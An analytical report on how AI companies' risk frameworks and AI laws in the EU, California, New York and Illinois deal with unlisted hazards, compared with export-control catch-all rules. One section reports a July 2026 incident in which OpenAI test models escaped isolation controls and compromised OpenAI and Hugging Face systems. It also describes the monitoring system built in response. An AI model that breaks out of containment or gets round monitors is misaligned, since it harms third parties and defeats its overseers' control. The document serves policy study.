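Users try far more things than any test team does. Developers monitor them partly with classifiers, programs that flag suspicious activity for investigators. Classifiers mostly learn from examples of harms that people already recognize, so they may miss new kinds of misuse. An investigator looking into an account for another reason is more likely to notice them. In the scoring study, only Meta scored above 25% for committing to look for new risks at this stage and to act on what it found.

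Outsiders sometimes notice what a developer has missed. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report rated the danger from AI that automates AI research. The independent evaluator METR reviewed that part and concluded, in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI might speed up research substantially before it could fully automate it. METR did not object to how Anthropic presented the evidence. It found this missing route to a listed hazard by checking Anthropic's reasoning, which it could do only because Anthropic had set it out.

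Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can demand an outside audit of these reports, but had not yet done so when The Next Web published *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In the case of the $2 billion fraud, the investors or their banks are the outsiders most likely to raise the alarm, and they may not know that a model was involved.

Incidents can also reveal a gap in the list if investigators look for one. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* (Collman, Rogero and Brewer) describes how the petroleum industry does this. A risk counts as "known" once the company has documented it, with either a plan to reduce it or a manager's signature accepting it. It counts as "unknown" if the company did not expect it, even if some employee did. After an accident or a near miss, investigators follow procedures designed to turn unknown risks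 into known ones.

OpenAI's incident response plan is less specific about this. It allows for a retrospective "if needed", but OpenAI does not describe any step at which staff ask whether the hazard should have been on the list. Similarly, no company in the scoring study got more than 10% for having a way to incorporate red-teaming findings into its risk models.

### Changing the framework

OpenAI's governance framework lets the Safety Advisory Group, the executive leadership, and a few senior staff, such as the head of preparedness and the general counsel, propose changes to it. The legal department oversees the process, and significant changes go to a board committee. OpenAI must publish those changes, with its reasons, within 30 days. It reviews the whole framework at least once a year, taking account of new capabilities and of incidents elsewhere in the industry.

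An investigator who discovers a new kind of misuse therefore has to persuade someone on that list to propose an amendment. The procedure makes changes easy for the public to follow but doesn't require anyone to answer the investigator. A year between full reviews is also slow for this field. Anthropic can in principle move faster through its regular Risk Reports.

#### Persuasion leaves the list and returns

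OpenAI removed persuasion from its list in April 2025 and restored it to a later one, and neither change followed the discovery of a new danger. When it removed persuasion, the company planned to rely on its usage policies and, according to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), on the Model Spec, its document on how models should behave.

Persuasion did not even become a Research Category. Mowshowitz objected strongly, because he thought including it had been one of the best features of the first version and other companies' frameworks lacked it. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe suggested to Fortune that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a wider issue for society and regulators.

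European regulators did address persuasion. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI names four risks that developers who sign it must always consider, including harmful manipulation. OpenAI's governance framework of May 2026, written partly to meet this code, covers the same four. OpenAI was therefore covering persuasion again after thirteen months, under a new name, and the law is by far the most likely reason.

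OpenAI's approach changed less than the list did. OpenAI still prefers to monitor for influence operations after release, much as it did when it dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework. That framework, which sets OpenAI's own thresholds, still does not track the risk. The legal requirement gave OpenAI a category to document but no test for it.

Other developers made different choices about the same risk. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework included harmful manipulation. Anthropic's policy at the time acknowledged that highly persuasive models might be dangerous but left persuasion out because the capability was "not yet sufficiently understood". All three companies knew about persuasion but disagreed about whether a risk that is hard to measure belongs in a framework, so better red teaming would not have resolved the disagreement.

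### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of some of its models, with safeguards reduced to see everything they could do. The models got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and of Hugging Face's. Nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. California has since sued OpenAI over the incident.

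OpenAI's framework already listed this hazard. OpenAI had tracked the risk of cyberattacks since 2023, and its Research Categories included models that undermine safeguards. A clause extending the framework to "any other severe risk" would not have improved its coverage of this hazard.

The gap was in the rules for models still in development. Under the 2025 Preparedness Framework, a model rated High needs safeguards before OpenAI deploys it, but only a model rated Critical also needs them during development. No model had triggered the development requirement by July 2026, because OpenAI did not rate any model Critical until Astra that September. The governance framework would not have reliably filled the gap either, because it applies to released models and only "in some cases" to those OpenAI uses internally.

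OpenAI's list covered development to some extent, but protection during development depended on a model's rating, which OpenAI bases on evaluations. A model could therefore undergo a risky test before anyone knew how dangerous it was. Monitoring had a related weakness, because OpenAI had concentrated it on the activities it considered most dangerous, mainly internal use of its frontier models and their largest training runs. Nobody was monitoring the model that escaped because the company had underestimated it, as its chief scientist acknowledged in Constantin's report.

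In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) set out what the company had changed. It had paused some training for two weeks, and its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) remained on hold. It had also introduced stricter isolation and a new monitoring system. The system works in stages:

1. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token, the small unit of text that a model produces.
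2. They pass possible problems to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and whatever reasoning is available.
3. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes.
4. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary and staff cannot show within 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

This monitoring is now required whenever models at least as capable as Sol, one of OpenAI's earlier models, use tools in evaluations or reinforcement learning. It increases the computation needed for that work by roughly 20%.

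The investigators look for unauthorized access, data theft, destructive behavior and attempts to defeat safeguards, whatever task the model was given, so nobody has to predict which task will go wrong. This makes the system a fairly good catch-all for models that act outside their instructions. It would be little use against the investment fraud, in which the model does what a paying customer asks.

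The planned rewrite of the Preparedness Framework is meant to bring these safeguards together across training and deployment. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described separate protections for research, internal deployment and external deployment. A framework organized this way would address the gap the incident exposed, but it would still need a way to find hazards that are not listed for any stage.

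### Estimating the chance of a missed danger

Collman, Rogero and Brewer wrote their critique in April 2025 for a series published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for warning that AI could cause human extinction. The views are their own. They reviewed five companies' frameworks, including OpenAI's 2023 version, and argue that the developers listed the dangers they could think of without estimating how likely they were to have missed one. They call the developers unreasonably confident for treating every omitted risk as small enough to ignore.

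They compare AI development to crossing a minefield. A sensible person avoids detectable mines, tries to get better at detecting mines, and allows for those that can't yet be detected. They think most frameworks do only the first of these well. They credit OpenAI with acknowledging unknown unknowns in 2023, but object that studying new risks "as they emerge" offers no protection before they emerge.

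Collman and colleagues' best example is persuasion. Anthropic's March 2025 policy called for a compelling case that no threat model outside its evaluations carried substantial risk, yet it left out persuasion because the company did not understand it well enough. That reason does not show that the risk is small. Collman and colleagues would have accepted an argument that the chance of catastrophe from extreme persuasion was below a stated percentage.

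A simple formula shows why the missing estimate matters. Suppose that a model has a dangerous capability. Let *p* be the chance that the capability is not on the developer's list, and *q* the chance that tests miss it if it is. Then

chance of missing the danger = *p* + (1 − *p*)*q*

If *p* is 20% and *q* is 10%, the total is 28%. Making the tests ten times as reliable cuts *q* to 1%, but the total falls only to about 21%. Halving *p* without changing the tests cuts the total to 19%. These figures are invented, but whenever *p* is large, the total stays large however good the tests for listed hazards are.

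Developers have made some allowance for *q*. In its governance framework, OpenAI treats a one-time test as showing the least a model can do, and it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule that out. This caution is hard to apply to *p*, since there is no threshold to assume the model has crossed. According to Collman and colleagues, however, a model's abilities tend to improve together, so a model that crosses a listed threshold may well have crossed an unlisted one too. It would make sense for developers to search hardest for new risks at that point.

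Collman and colleagues argue that an engineer should estimate *p* even if nobody knows how, by writing down a guess and then improving it. They add that publishing the number gives critics something to dispute, and they cite NASA, which often publishes estimates of the chance of catastrophic failure. But NASA can draw on long experience with rockets and their parts, and a made-up 2% for unknown AI hazards could reassure people more than giving no estimate would.

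Two teams could estimate how many hazards are missing from a list by searching separately and comparing their results, much as ecologists estimate the fish in a lake by catching some, marking them and fishing again. Suppose one team finds 12 hazards, the other finds 10, and 6 appear on both lists. The first team found 60% of what the second team found, so its 12 hazards are perhaps 60% of a total of 20. Together the teams have found 16, which suggests that about four are missing. The true number is probably higher, because teams that have read the same papers tend to overlook the same things. A developer could still publish the estimate with its assumptions and improve it after each incident.

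#### Anthropic's answer

The closest thing to a developer's reply is Anthropic's claim, in its August 2026 Risk Report, that its threat modeling for misaligned AI is sufficient. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* notes that Anthropic does not present its threat models as a complete list of dangers. For dangers outside those models, Anthropic relies partly on safeguards built for its priority risks.

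On this view, a developer can reduce the harm from a missed danger without knowing how likely it is to have missed one. That is a reasonable answer where the safeguards also work against missed dangers. Secure storage, for example, protects a model from thieves whatever they plan to do with it. Other safeguards work only against the hazard they were built for. Anthropic's overall risk ratings, such as "low", are also too broad to show how much risk the company has allowed for dangers outside its threat models.

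The August report also shows that Anthropic's assessments are uncertain even for risks it has studied closely. According to a commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that, for one unreleased model, Anthropic was "less confident in this assessment" than in earlier reports because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements.

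Anthropic also disclosed that a gap in its classifiers for chemical and biological weapons had gone unnoticed for eleven months, and it revised its past rating of that risk. The risk has been among its highest priorities for years, with its own thresholds, tests and safeguards. Anthropic is presumably more likely to overlook a hazard that nobody at the company is assigned to watch.

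## How AI laws define the risks they cover

Developers choose which hazards to include in a voluntary framework, but when a law requires the framework, the law's definition of risk sets the minimum. Legislators have written that definition in two very different ways. The EU's AI Act describes the features that make a risk serious enough to count and leaves developers to identify the risks that have them. California's SB 53 sets a level of harm and covers only the ways of causing it that the law lists. New York and Illinois have copied California's definition almost word for word.

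### The EU's open definition

The AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risk. The definition, set out in the European Commission's *Article 3*, has three requirements:

- The risk is "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. These are capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.
- It has a significant impact on the EU market. This can be because the models reach so many people, or because they harm, or could foreseeably harm, people's health, safety or fundamental rights, public security, or society more broadly.
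- It can spread at scale across the value chain, which runs from the developer through the companies that build products on its model.

The EU AI Act's definition of systemic risk does not mention any weapon, crime or technique, and it sets no threshold for deaths or losses. EU legislators could have written a list, as they did in the Digital Services Act, which names four categories of systemic risk for very large online platforms.

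The EU AI Act's definition covers actual effects as well as foreseeable ones, so a harm that nobody could have predicted can meet it once it has happened. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is narrower in this respect, covering only "foreseeable and material" risks. The EU definition also doesn't require the harm to come from a single incident. A thousand unconnected frauds of $2 million each could count together if the same capability made them possible.

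The link to high-impact capabilities is the strictest requirement. Read literally, it excludes any harm, however serious, that a much weaker model could cause equally well. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's detailed rules on systemic risk favored a narrow reading. They assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties, and they asked the Commission to state that the duties apply only to risks specific to the frontier of capabilities. On that reading, a risk could drop out of the definition once ordinary models gain the same capabilities, even though more people could then cause the harm.

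### Searching for a fifth risk

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets out a procedure for applying the definition. Signing the code is voluntary, and the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that developers may show they comply with the Act in other ways. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part of the Code that covers systemic risk. Signatories must always assess four specified risks: CBRN threats, loss of control, cyber offense, and harmful manipulation. Before releasing a model, they must also search for others:

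1. The developer compiles a list of risks that the model might pose, starting from five broad types of harm that match those in the Act. The Code gives examples to draw on, including major accidents, economic security, public mental health, non-human welfare and concentration of power. The developer must also consider outside research, what it knows about this model and similar ones, past incidents and near misses, and anything relevant that the EU's AI Office has passed on.
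2. It analyzes the nature of each risk. Three features are essential, and they repeat the three requirements of the legal definition. Six others add weight, such as how fast the harm could happen, how hard it would be to reverse, and whether it could set off other risks.
3. It also looks at where each risk comes from. The Code lists 14 capabilities, 10 tendencies in a model's behavior and 13 other factors, such as the number of users, and describes these lists as incomplete.
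4. It decides which of the risks are systemic.

The $2 billion investment fraud would probably pass the first step, because economic security is among the examples. The Code also lists the abilities to deceive and to plan over long periods as sources of risk. The developer could still reject the fraud in the final step, because older models can also write a false prospectus and one fraud of this size would barely affect the EU economy. But the definition concerns the risk from the model, not from one customer. The case for including fraud would be much stronger if a new model could sustain hundreds of such schemes at once, each with consistent lies to thousands of investors.

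A large enough fraud might be covered without the open search, because the Code describes harmful manipulation as targeting "large populations or high-stakes decision-makers", including through deception. That could plausibly include a scheme that deceived half a million small savers, but probably not one that deceived twelve rich families.

If the developer identifies fraud as a systemic risk, it must treat fraud much like the four specified risks. It must write scenarios, evaluate the model, estimate the probability and severity of the harm, and decide whether the risk is acceptable. It may proceed only if the risks are acceptable. Otherwise it must take measures such as restricting the model, adding safeguards or withdrawing it, and assess the risks again.

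For the four specified risks, the Code requires developers to define measurable tiers based on what a model can do. For any other risk, they may use different criteria if such tiers are unsuitable, so a danger that nobody yet knows how to test for can still stop a release. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, by contrast, tracks only capabilities that OpenAI can measure.

The Code requires open-ended testing for unexpected behavior, but as part of evaluating risks the developer has already identified. The first step, identifying risks, relies on research, monitoring and incident reports, and does not expressly require anyone to explore the new model. A tester studying cyberattacks may find a different risk, and the Code allows developers to go back and repeat earlier steps. But this falls short of the dedicated search before release that Stelling and colleagues looked for in companies' frameworks.

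A developer must normally update its assessment of its most capable models at least every six months, and sooner if a serious incident undermines it. The AI Act defines a serious incident by its result, such as a death or serious harm to health, property or the environment, whether or not the cause was a listed risk. A signatory that learned of its model's role in the fraud would arguably have to report it under the Code within 15 days, as serious harm to property, and consider it in its next search for risks.

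### What the AI Office can see and do

The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. By the time a signatory puts a model on the market, it must normally give the Office a Model Report. The report describes how the signatory searched for risks, what it assumed about the model's use, which systemic risks it found and why it considers them acceptable. It also contains the results of relevant evaluations, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each.

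The Code does not expressly require the report to list the risks that the developer considered and rejected. Signatories do have to keep track of their key decisions and show them to the Office on request, so the Office can find out why a developer dismissed a risk such as fraud.

Since August 2, 2026, the EU AI Office has been able to request documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, require corrective measures and impose fines, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The Office can also order a developer to take a model off the market, as Gao (2026) reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The EU has postponed its rules for some high-risk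 AI systems, but Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that the delay does not directly affect the Office's powers over general-purpose models.

The Office began using its powers quickly. On August 24 it sent developers its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties. The Office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, so outsiders and employees can report dangers that a developer has missed.

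The EU's AI Office has few people to follow up on the information it receives. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in July 2026. A year earlier, the experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter had recommended 100 for the Office's AI safety unit. They had also warned that it was "nobody's job" there to scan the frontier of AI development, and proposed a foresight unit to do so. After the Hugging Face break-in, Gao reported that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, had complained that the EU learned of it from a company blog post. For now, noticing an unlisted risk is usually left to the developer.

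### Has anyone named a fifth risk?

There is little public sign that the open search has added anything. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, for example, covers only the four specified risks.

One explanation is that the Code's four risk categories are broad enough to cover many newer concerns. For example, Anthropic's policy has a separate threshold for AI that can automate research, but the Code's description of loss of control already includes models that create or improve AI systems on their own. A developer could therefore take a new danger seriously and still treat it as part of an existing category.

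The public sees only part of the record. Signatories have to publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may remove sensitive material, so a developer might have identified a fifth risk and told only the AI Office.

The Commission seems to expect developers to look beyond the four specified risks. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reported the Commission's announcement that developers of the most advanced models must address cybersecurity, harmful manipulation, loss of human control and threats to fundamental rights. The last of these is one of the five broad types of harm, but not one of the four specified risks. However, a press announcement is a weak guide to how the Office will enforce the rules, and this one, as reported, left out CBRN, which is one of the four.

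The Office could ask every signatory for its full list of candidate hazards, including the rejected ones. Comparing the lists would reveal hazards that some developers had considered and others had not. The Office could also use the overlap between the lists to estimate how many hazards all the developers had missed. Developers can't make these comparisons themselves because the lists are confidential.

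### California's closed set of routes

SB 53 uses its definition of catastrophic risk to decide what a developer's framework must cover. The text in AGORA has two main parts. The first is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to harm above the threshold given earlier (over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property losses, in one incident). The second is a list of what the model must be doing:

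- giving expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evading the control of its developer or user

A risk must satisfy both parts of the definition. Suppose a city uses a model to control the chemicals at its water plant, with an engineer supervising. The model misreads a sensor, and the water seriously injures 80 people. The harm is well above the threshold, and anyone who thought about the plant could have foreseen it. But nobody was making a weapon, an honest mistake is not normally assault, and the model never evaded anyone's control. The accident is therefore outside the definition, no matter how many people it injures.

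An EU developer would at least have to consider such an accident, because the Code lists major accidents among its examples and unreliable performance among its sources of risk. The developer might then argue that a clumsy mistake is not specific to high-impact capabilities. But a city might let only a very capable model run its water plant, so it is unclear whether that argument would succeed.

California's definition doesn't cover the investment fraud because the customer read the results every morning. If he instead went on a long vacation and left the model to run the scheme, it would be committing theft by false pretense without meaningful oversight, and the definition would probably apply. The investors would lose the same money either way. The distinction has some logic, since a criminal who directs a model can be prosecuted in the ordinary way, while an autonomous model may have nobody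 directing it. But a framework is meant to make the developer prepare before release, and the developer may need to prepare just as much for supervised fraud.

SB 53 also excludes harm from information that is already publicly available in similar form from a source other than an AI model, and it does not count a fall in the value of equity as a loss of property. If a customer used a model to promote a real company's shares, and investors lost $2 billion when the price collapsed, the loss might not count even if nobody was supervising the model.

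Besides the framework, the definition affects developers' reports on risks from internal use, the ban on misleading statements about risk, the main duty to report incidents and part of the protection for whistleblowers. SB 53 protects certain employees who report a violation of the law, or a serious public danger if it results from a catastrophic risk. An employee who warned about the water plant might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law instead.

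Developers can add risks that are not on the list to their own frameworks, and the state can penalize a large developer for failing to follow its framework. It is less clear whether that penalty would apply to an added hazard such as supervised fraud. SB 53 defines a framework as a set of protocols for managing catastrophic risks, so the company could argue that its promise about fraud is not legally part of the framework. If that argument failed, the company would have a liability that its competitors had avoided. Either way, it has a reason to put the promise in a different document.

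### Who can extend the list

Every year, starting by January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update SB 53's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". These definitions determine who the law covers. The legislators evidently expected the technology and the companies to change, but they did not require the same regular review of the dangers listed in the definition of "catastrophic risk". Adding a danger to that list requires a new statute. A federal law could also displace the definition by preempting SB 53.

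New York's RAISE Act originally had its own definition, though Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes that it relied on the same general categories of conduct. The amended text uses California's wording (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*). In July 2026, Illinois became the third state with such a law (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the Illinois definition "virtually identical" to the other two.

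New York and Illinois both allow wider recommendations than California does. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can use its annual report to suggest changes to any part of the state's act, including the list of routes. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as engrossed in the Senate, gives the state's emergency management agency a similar role. It also requires large developers to hire independent auditors each year, but the auditors check compliance with the law, so they have no particular reason to look for hazards it doesn't cover.

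| Law | Is the list open? | Who can add a risk | Deadline for reporting incidents | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | Yes | The developer, through its own search | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | No | The legislature | 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | No | The legislature; a state office can recommend changes | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
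| Illinois SB 315 (Senate bill) | No | The legislature; a state agency can recommend changes | 72 hours | $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation |

New York's office has one power that comes close to an open clause. It may consider additional reporting or publication requirements if they would promote safety and transparency in line with the act's purpose. Without waiting for the legislature, it might use this power to ask developers what dangers they have found outside the three routes. A developer could object that the act covers only catastrophic risk as it defines the term, and even a successful rule would produce information rather than safeguards.

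Legislation can take a long time. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, New York's legislature passed the act in June 2025, and the governor signed it that December and an amended version in March 2026. It takes effect in January 2027, about nineteen months after the legislature passed it, and developers release several generations of models in that time. An amendment that added one route to harm might move faster, particularly after a disaster.

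### Does the open search have limits?

Developers can reasonably object that a search for risks to "society as a whole" has no natural end. Nobody could test a model for every effect on mental health, the environment and the concentration of power. A company could search in good faith, miss a danger, and face a regulator who finds it obvious in hindsight.

These broad headings are only a starting point for identifying risks. A risk must still be specific to the most advanced capabilities, have a significant impact and be able to spread at scale. If the scope is in doubt, signatories to the Code should interpret it in good faith, considering how likely and severe the harm is. Their effort should also be proportionate to the risk.

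Of these limits, the link to capability narrows the definition most, because it excludes harms that existing tools can cause just as easily, much as OpenAI's "net new" criterion does. Foreseeability is also a fair limit on what a developer must find in advance, even though an unforeseen harm can count after it happens. Severity is the weak limit, because neither the Act nor the Code gives a figure for "significant impact", so two careful developers could study the same fraud and reach opposite conclusions. California's law does set a dollar threshold, which a $2 billion loss would meet.

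The EU could fix much of this without closing its list. SB 53 combines a numerical threshold with a fixed set of routes, but a threshold doesn't require a fixed set. The AI Office could publish guidance that treats a risk as significant if it could cause, say, more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than €1 billion in losses, by any route. Developers would then know how much harm makes a risk worth assessing, and the water plant and the supervised fraud would both be large enough. They would still have to argue about whether the harm is specific to advanced models, which is harder to settle with a number.

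## How the export-control catch-all works

California's SB 53 lists the routes to harm a developer must consider, while the EU's AI Act leaves them open. Export-control law has long combined the two approaches. Its catch-all clauses name the uses governments fear, such as making nuclear weapons, and most of these clauses apply to any goods a buyer might put to those uses.

### The control list and its gaps

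Most goods can cross a border without a license. The main exceptions are the items on a control list, many of which are dual-use, meaning they have both civil and military applications. Dual-use items need not look dangerous; the UK government's *UK Strategic Export Controls 2025* gives aluminium alloys, bearings and lasers as examples. The EU's list covers more than 1,800 items, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026), which covers export controls in 2024.

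An exporter compares a product's technical specifications with the entries on a control list. If a pump matches an entry, the exporter needs a license for at least some destinations. If it falls just short, the exporter can normally ship it without one. An engineer can make this comparison from a data sheet without knowing anything about the customer.

This precision also helps a buyer building a weapon. He can order a model just below the listed specification, or an everyday part that nobody thought to list. In the 1980s Iraq equipped its weapons programs partly with ordinary industrial goods from Western suppliers, including goods that were not on any control list. Lists also change slowly, because most entries come from agreements among groups of supplier countries. In January 2024 the European Commission proposed adding to the EU's list items that those groups had not controlled because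 their decisions were delayed.

The United States responded to the weakness of lists with the Enhanced Proliferation Control Initiative, whose regulations date from 1991. A trade group, the Industry Coalition on Technology Transfer, later described the change in a letter in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Record of Comments*. The government removed some items from control, but an exporter who knew that one of them was going to a weapons program now had to apply for a license, which gave exporters more reason to consider who their customers were.

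### Knowing and being told

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Department of Commerce, runs this system. Its catch-all clauses are in Part 744 of the Export Administration Regulations. *EAR Part 744*, a presentation by Tongele, Johnson and colleagues at BIS, defines a catch-all as a license requirement for certain end uses or end users, on items that would not otherwise need a license for their destination. An end use is what the buyer will do with the item.

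The core clauses cover every item subject to the regulations, however simple, if it is for one of these uses:

- **Nuclear.** Making nuclear explosives, running nuclear facilities that are not under international safeguards, and a few sensitive activities, such as separating isotopes, even under safeguards. This clause exempts 22 countries, including Canada and Japan.
- **Missiles and drones.** Building systems to deliver weapons of mass destruction, or any system with a range of at least 300 kilometers in certain countries.
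- **Chemical and biological weapons.** Developing, making or storing them anywhere in the world.

Other clauses cover military and military-intelligence uses in particular countries. Part 744 also restricts what Americans can do to support these activities, so an American consultant may need a license to advise a foreign missile program even if no American goods are involved.

The first trigger is the exporter's knowledge. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Control Policy* (2024), an edition of Part 744, requires a license if the exporter knows, at the time of export, that the item will be used "directly or indirectly" in one of the nuclear activities. Knowledge also includes "an awareness of a high probability" that something is true or will happen, according to the definition quoted in the Bureau's *Revised "Knowledge" Definition, Revision of "Red Flags" Guidance and Safe Harbor* (2004).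 The government can infer this awareness if a person consciously disregarded known facts or willfully avoided learning them. A sales manager who suspects that a customer makes centrifuges, but avoids asking so that he can later deny knowing, may therefore count as knowing.

The missile clause is broader. It also requires a license when an exporter knows that an item is for a rocket or drone in one of the listed countries but can't determine its range or whether it will carry weapons of mass destruction.

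The second trigger is a government notice from BIS that a particular sale needs a license because there is an "unacceptable risk" that the item will end up in a forbidden activity. Exporters call these notices "is informed" letters. BIS does not have to show that the exporter knew about the risk, and if the goods are already on their way, the exporter must stop the shipment and apply for a license. An exporter who already knows about a forbidden use cannot use the lack of a letter as a defense.

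The two triggers let the law use what both the seller and the government know. The seller sees the order and talks to the customer, while the government has intelligence reports and may have seen the same buyer approach other companies. A system that relied only on sellers would miss buyers with a good cover story.

BIS also gives public notice through the Entity List, which names companies, people and addresses and states what needs a license when one of them is involved in a sale. For an exporter, looking up a name is much easier than judging a customer's intentions. A committee of officials from several departments decides who goes on the list. It needs reasonable cause, based on specific facts, to believe that a party is acting against American security or foreign policy interests or poses a significant risk of doing so. Tongele and colleagues' examples include supporting terrorism and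 preventing BIS from checking how a buyer has used its goods.

### Red flags

The Bureau of Industry and Security lists warning signs, or red flags, in *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732* to help exporters recognize a forbidden use. Examples are a small bakery that orders several sophisticated lasers, a customer who pays cash for a very expensive item, and a buyer who knows little about a product but still wants it. The list is illustrative, so a seller can't ignore a suspicious fact just because it isn't listed.

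If nothing looks suspicious, the exporter may generally take the customer's word and has no duty to investigate. If there is a red flag, the exporter must look into it and then reconsider the sale. The sale can go ahead if there is a good explanation. Otherwise, the exporter should drop the sale or send BIS the facts, usually as a license application. If the exporter ships anyway, BIS may find that it had "knowledge".

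One red flag leads to questions rather than a ban because a single flag can leave the probability of a weapons program low, while several together can make it high. Suppose, using invented figures, that one order in 10,000 is for a weapons program, and that any given red flag appears in half of those orders but in only 1% of innocent ones. If the flags are independent, each one multiplies the odds of a weapons program by 50. The probability is then about 0.5% after one flag, 20% after two, and about 93% after three. Real red flags are seldom independent, since an honest but inexperienced buyer may raise several at once.

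Those facts may be scattered across a company, with one employee hearing that the customer has refused installation and another seeing the odd delivery address. BIS warns that it can attribute an employee's knowledge to the whole firm, and it expects companies to pass such information to senior staff who can evaluate it. A company must not "self-blind", for example by having its salespeople tell customers not to discuss how they will use the product, and BIS would usually treat doing so as an aggravating factor.

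### An order for forty pumps

Suppose an American manufacturer receives an order for 40 vacuum pumps from a food-packaging company abroad. The manufacturer might deal with it like this:

1. It compares the pump with the control list. The pump falls below the listed specifications, so the list does not require a license.
2. It checks the buyer and the shipping company against the Entity List and the government's other lists, and finds neither.
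3. It reads the order more closely. The buyer wants seals that resist corrosive gas, which food packaging doesn't need, and has declined the usual installation. The final address belongs to a freight company.
4. It asks the buyer who will use the pumps, where, and for what.

The buyer might reply that it also supplies a fertilizer plant, that the plant has its own engineers, and that the freight company is only storing the pumps. If the plant confirms this, the manufacturer can ship. If the buyer is evasive, the manufacturer should turn down the order or apply for a license. If the manufacturer learns from an email that the pumps are for a uranium enrichment plant in a country the nuclear clause does not exempt, it must have a license, even though the pumps are not on any list.

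Officials reviewing the application would ask whether the pumps suit the stated use, how much they matter for nuclear purposes, and whether the buyer has a history of secret purchasing. They would also consider the country's record on nuclear proliferation and any intelligence about its plans. The manufacturer could not have answered most of these questions itself, and the law requires it only to recognize that the sale needs a government decision.

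A more careful buyer would order standard seals, accept installation and give the address of a real factory. The manufacturer would then see no red flags and could lawfully ship the pumps unless BIS had learned of the plan and sent a notice.

### The European version

The EU's catch-all clauses are in Regulation 2021/821. Article 4 covers unlisted dual-use items for three kinds of use: chemical, biological or nuclear weapons and the missiles that carry them; military purposes in a country under an arms embargo; and parts for weapons that someone has exported from the EU illegally. What happens next depends on how the exporter comes to know of the use:

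- **Informed.** If the national authority tells the exporter that the items "are or may be intended" for such a use, the exporter needs a license.
- **Aware.** If the exporter knows that the items are intended for such a use, it must tell the authority, which decides whether to require a license.
- **Grounds for suspecting.** If the exporter has reason to suspect such a use, it needs a license, but only in countries that have chosen to adopt this rule.

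In the pump example, an American manufacturer that learned of the enrichment plant would automatically need a license. Under the basic EU rule, a European manufacturer that learned of a nuclear weapons program would have to report it and wait for a decision. The European authority therefore hears about the sale even if it decides not to require a license.

EU countries differ on whether an exporter's suspicion is enough to require a license application. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/821 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a notice of national measures published in May, shows that 16 of the 27 member states have adopted the suspicion rule in Article 4, including Belgium, where only the Flemish and Walloon regions have done so. Germany, France and the Netherlands have not. A Swedish company that merely suspects that its pumps are for a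 weapons program must apply for a license, whereas a German company with the same suspicion need not, unless it becomes aware of the use or the authority informs it. A buyer could avoid the suspicion rule by ordering from a country that hasn't adopted it.

The rules also differ for brokers, who arrange sales of goods between other countries. In the Czech Republic, an exporter with grounds for suspicion needs a license, but a broker with the same grounds only has to notify the authority, which may then require a license.

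#### Surveillance equipment

Article 5 is a separate clause for unlisted cyber-surveillance items. Respectus' *EU*, a glossary for exporters, gives the legal definition of cyber-surveillance items as those specially designed to covertly monitor people by collecting or analyzing data from information and telecommunication systems. The clause applies if such an item is intended for internal repression or serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law. In the regulation's preamble, on EUR-Lex, legislators explain that people responsible for such violations might misuse unlisted surveillance items.

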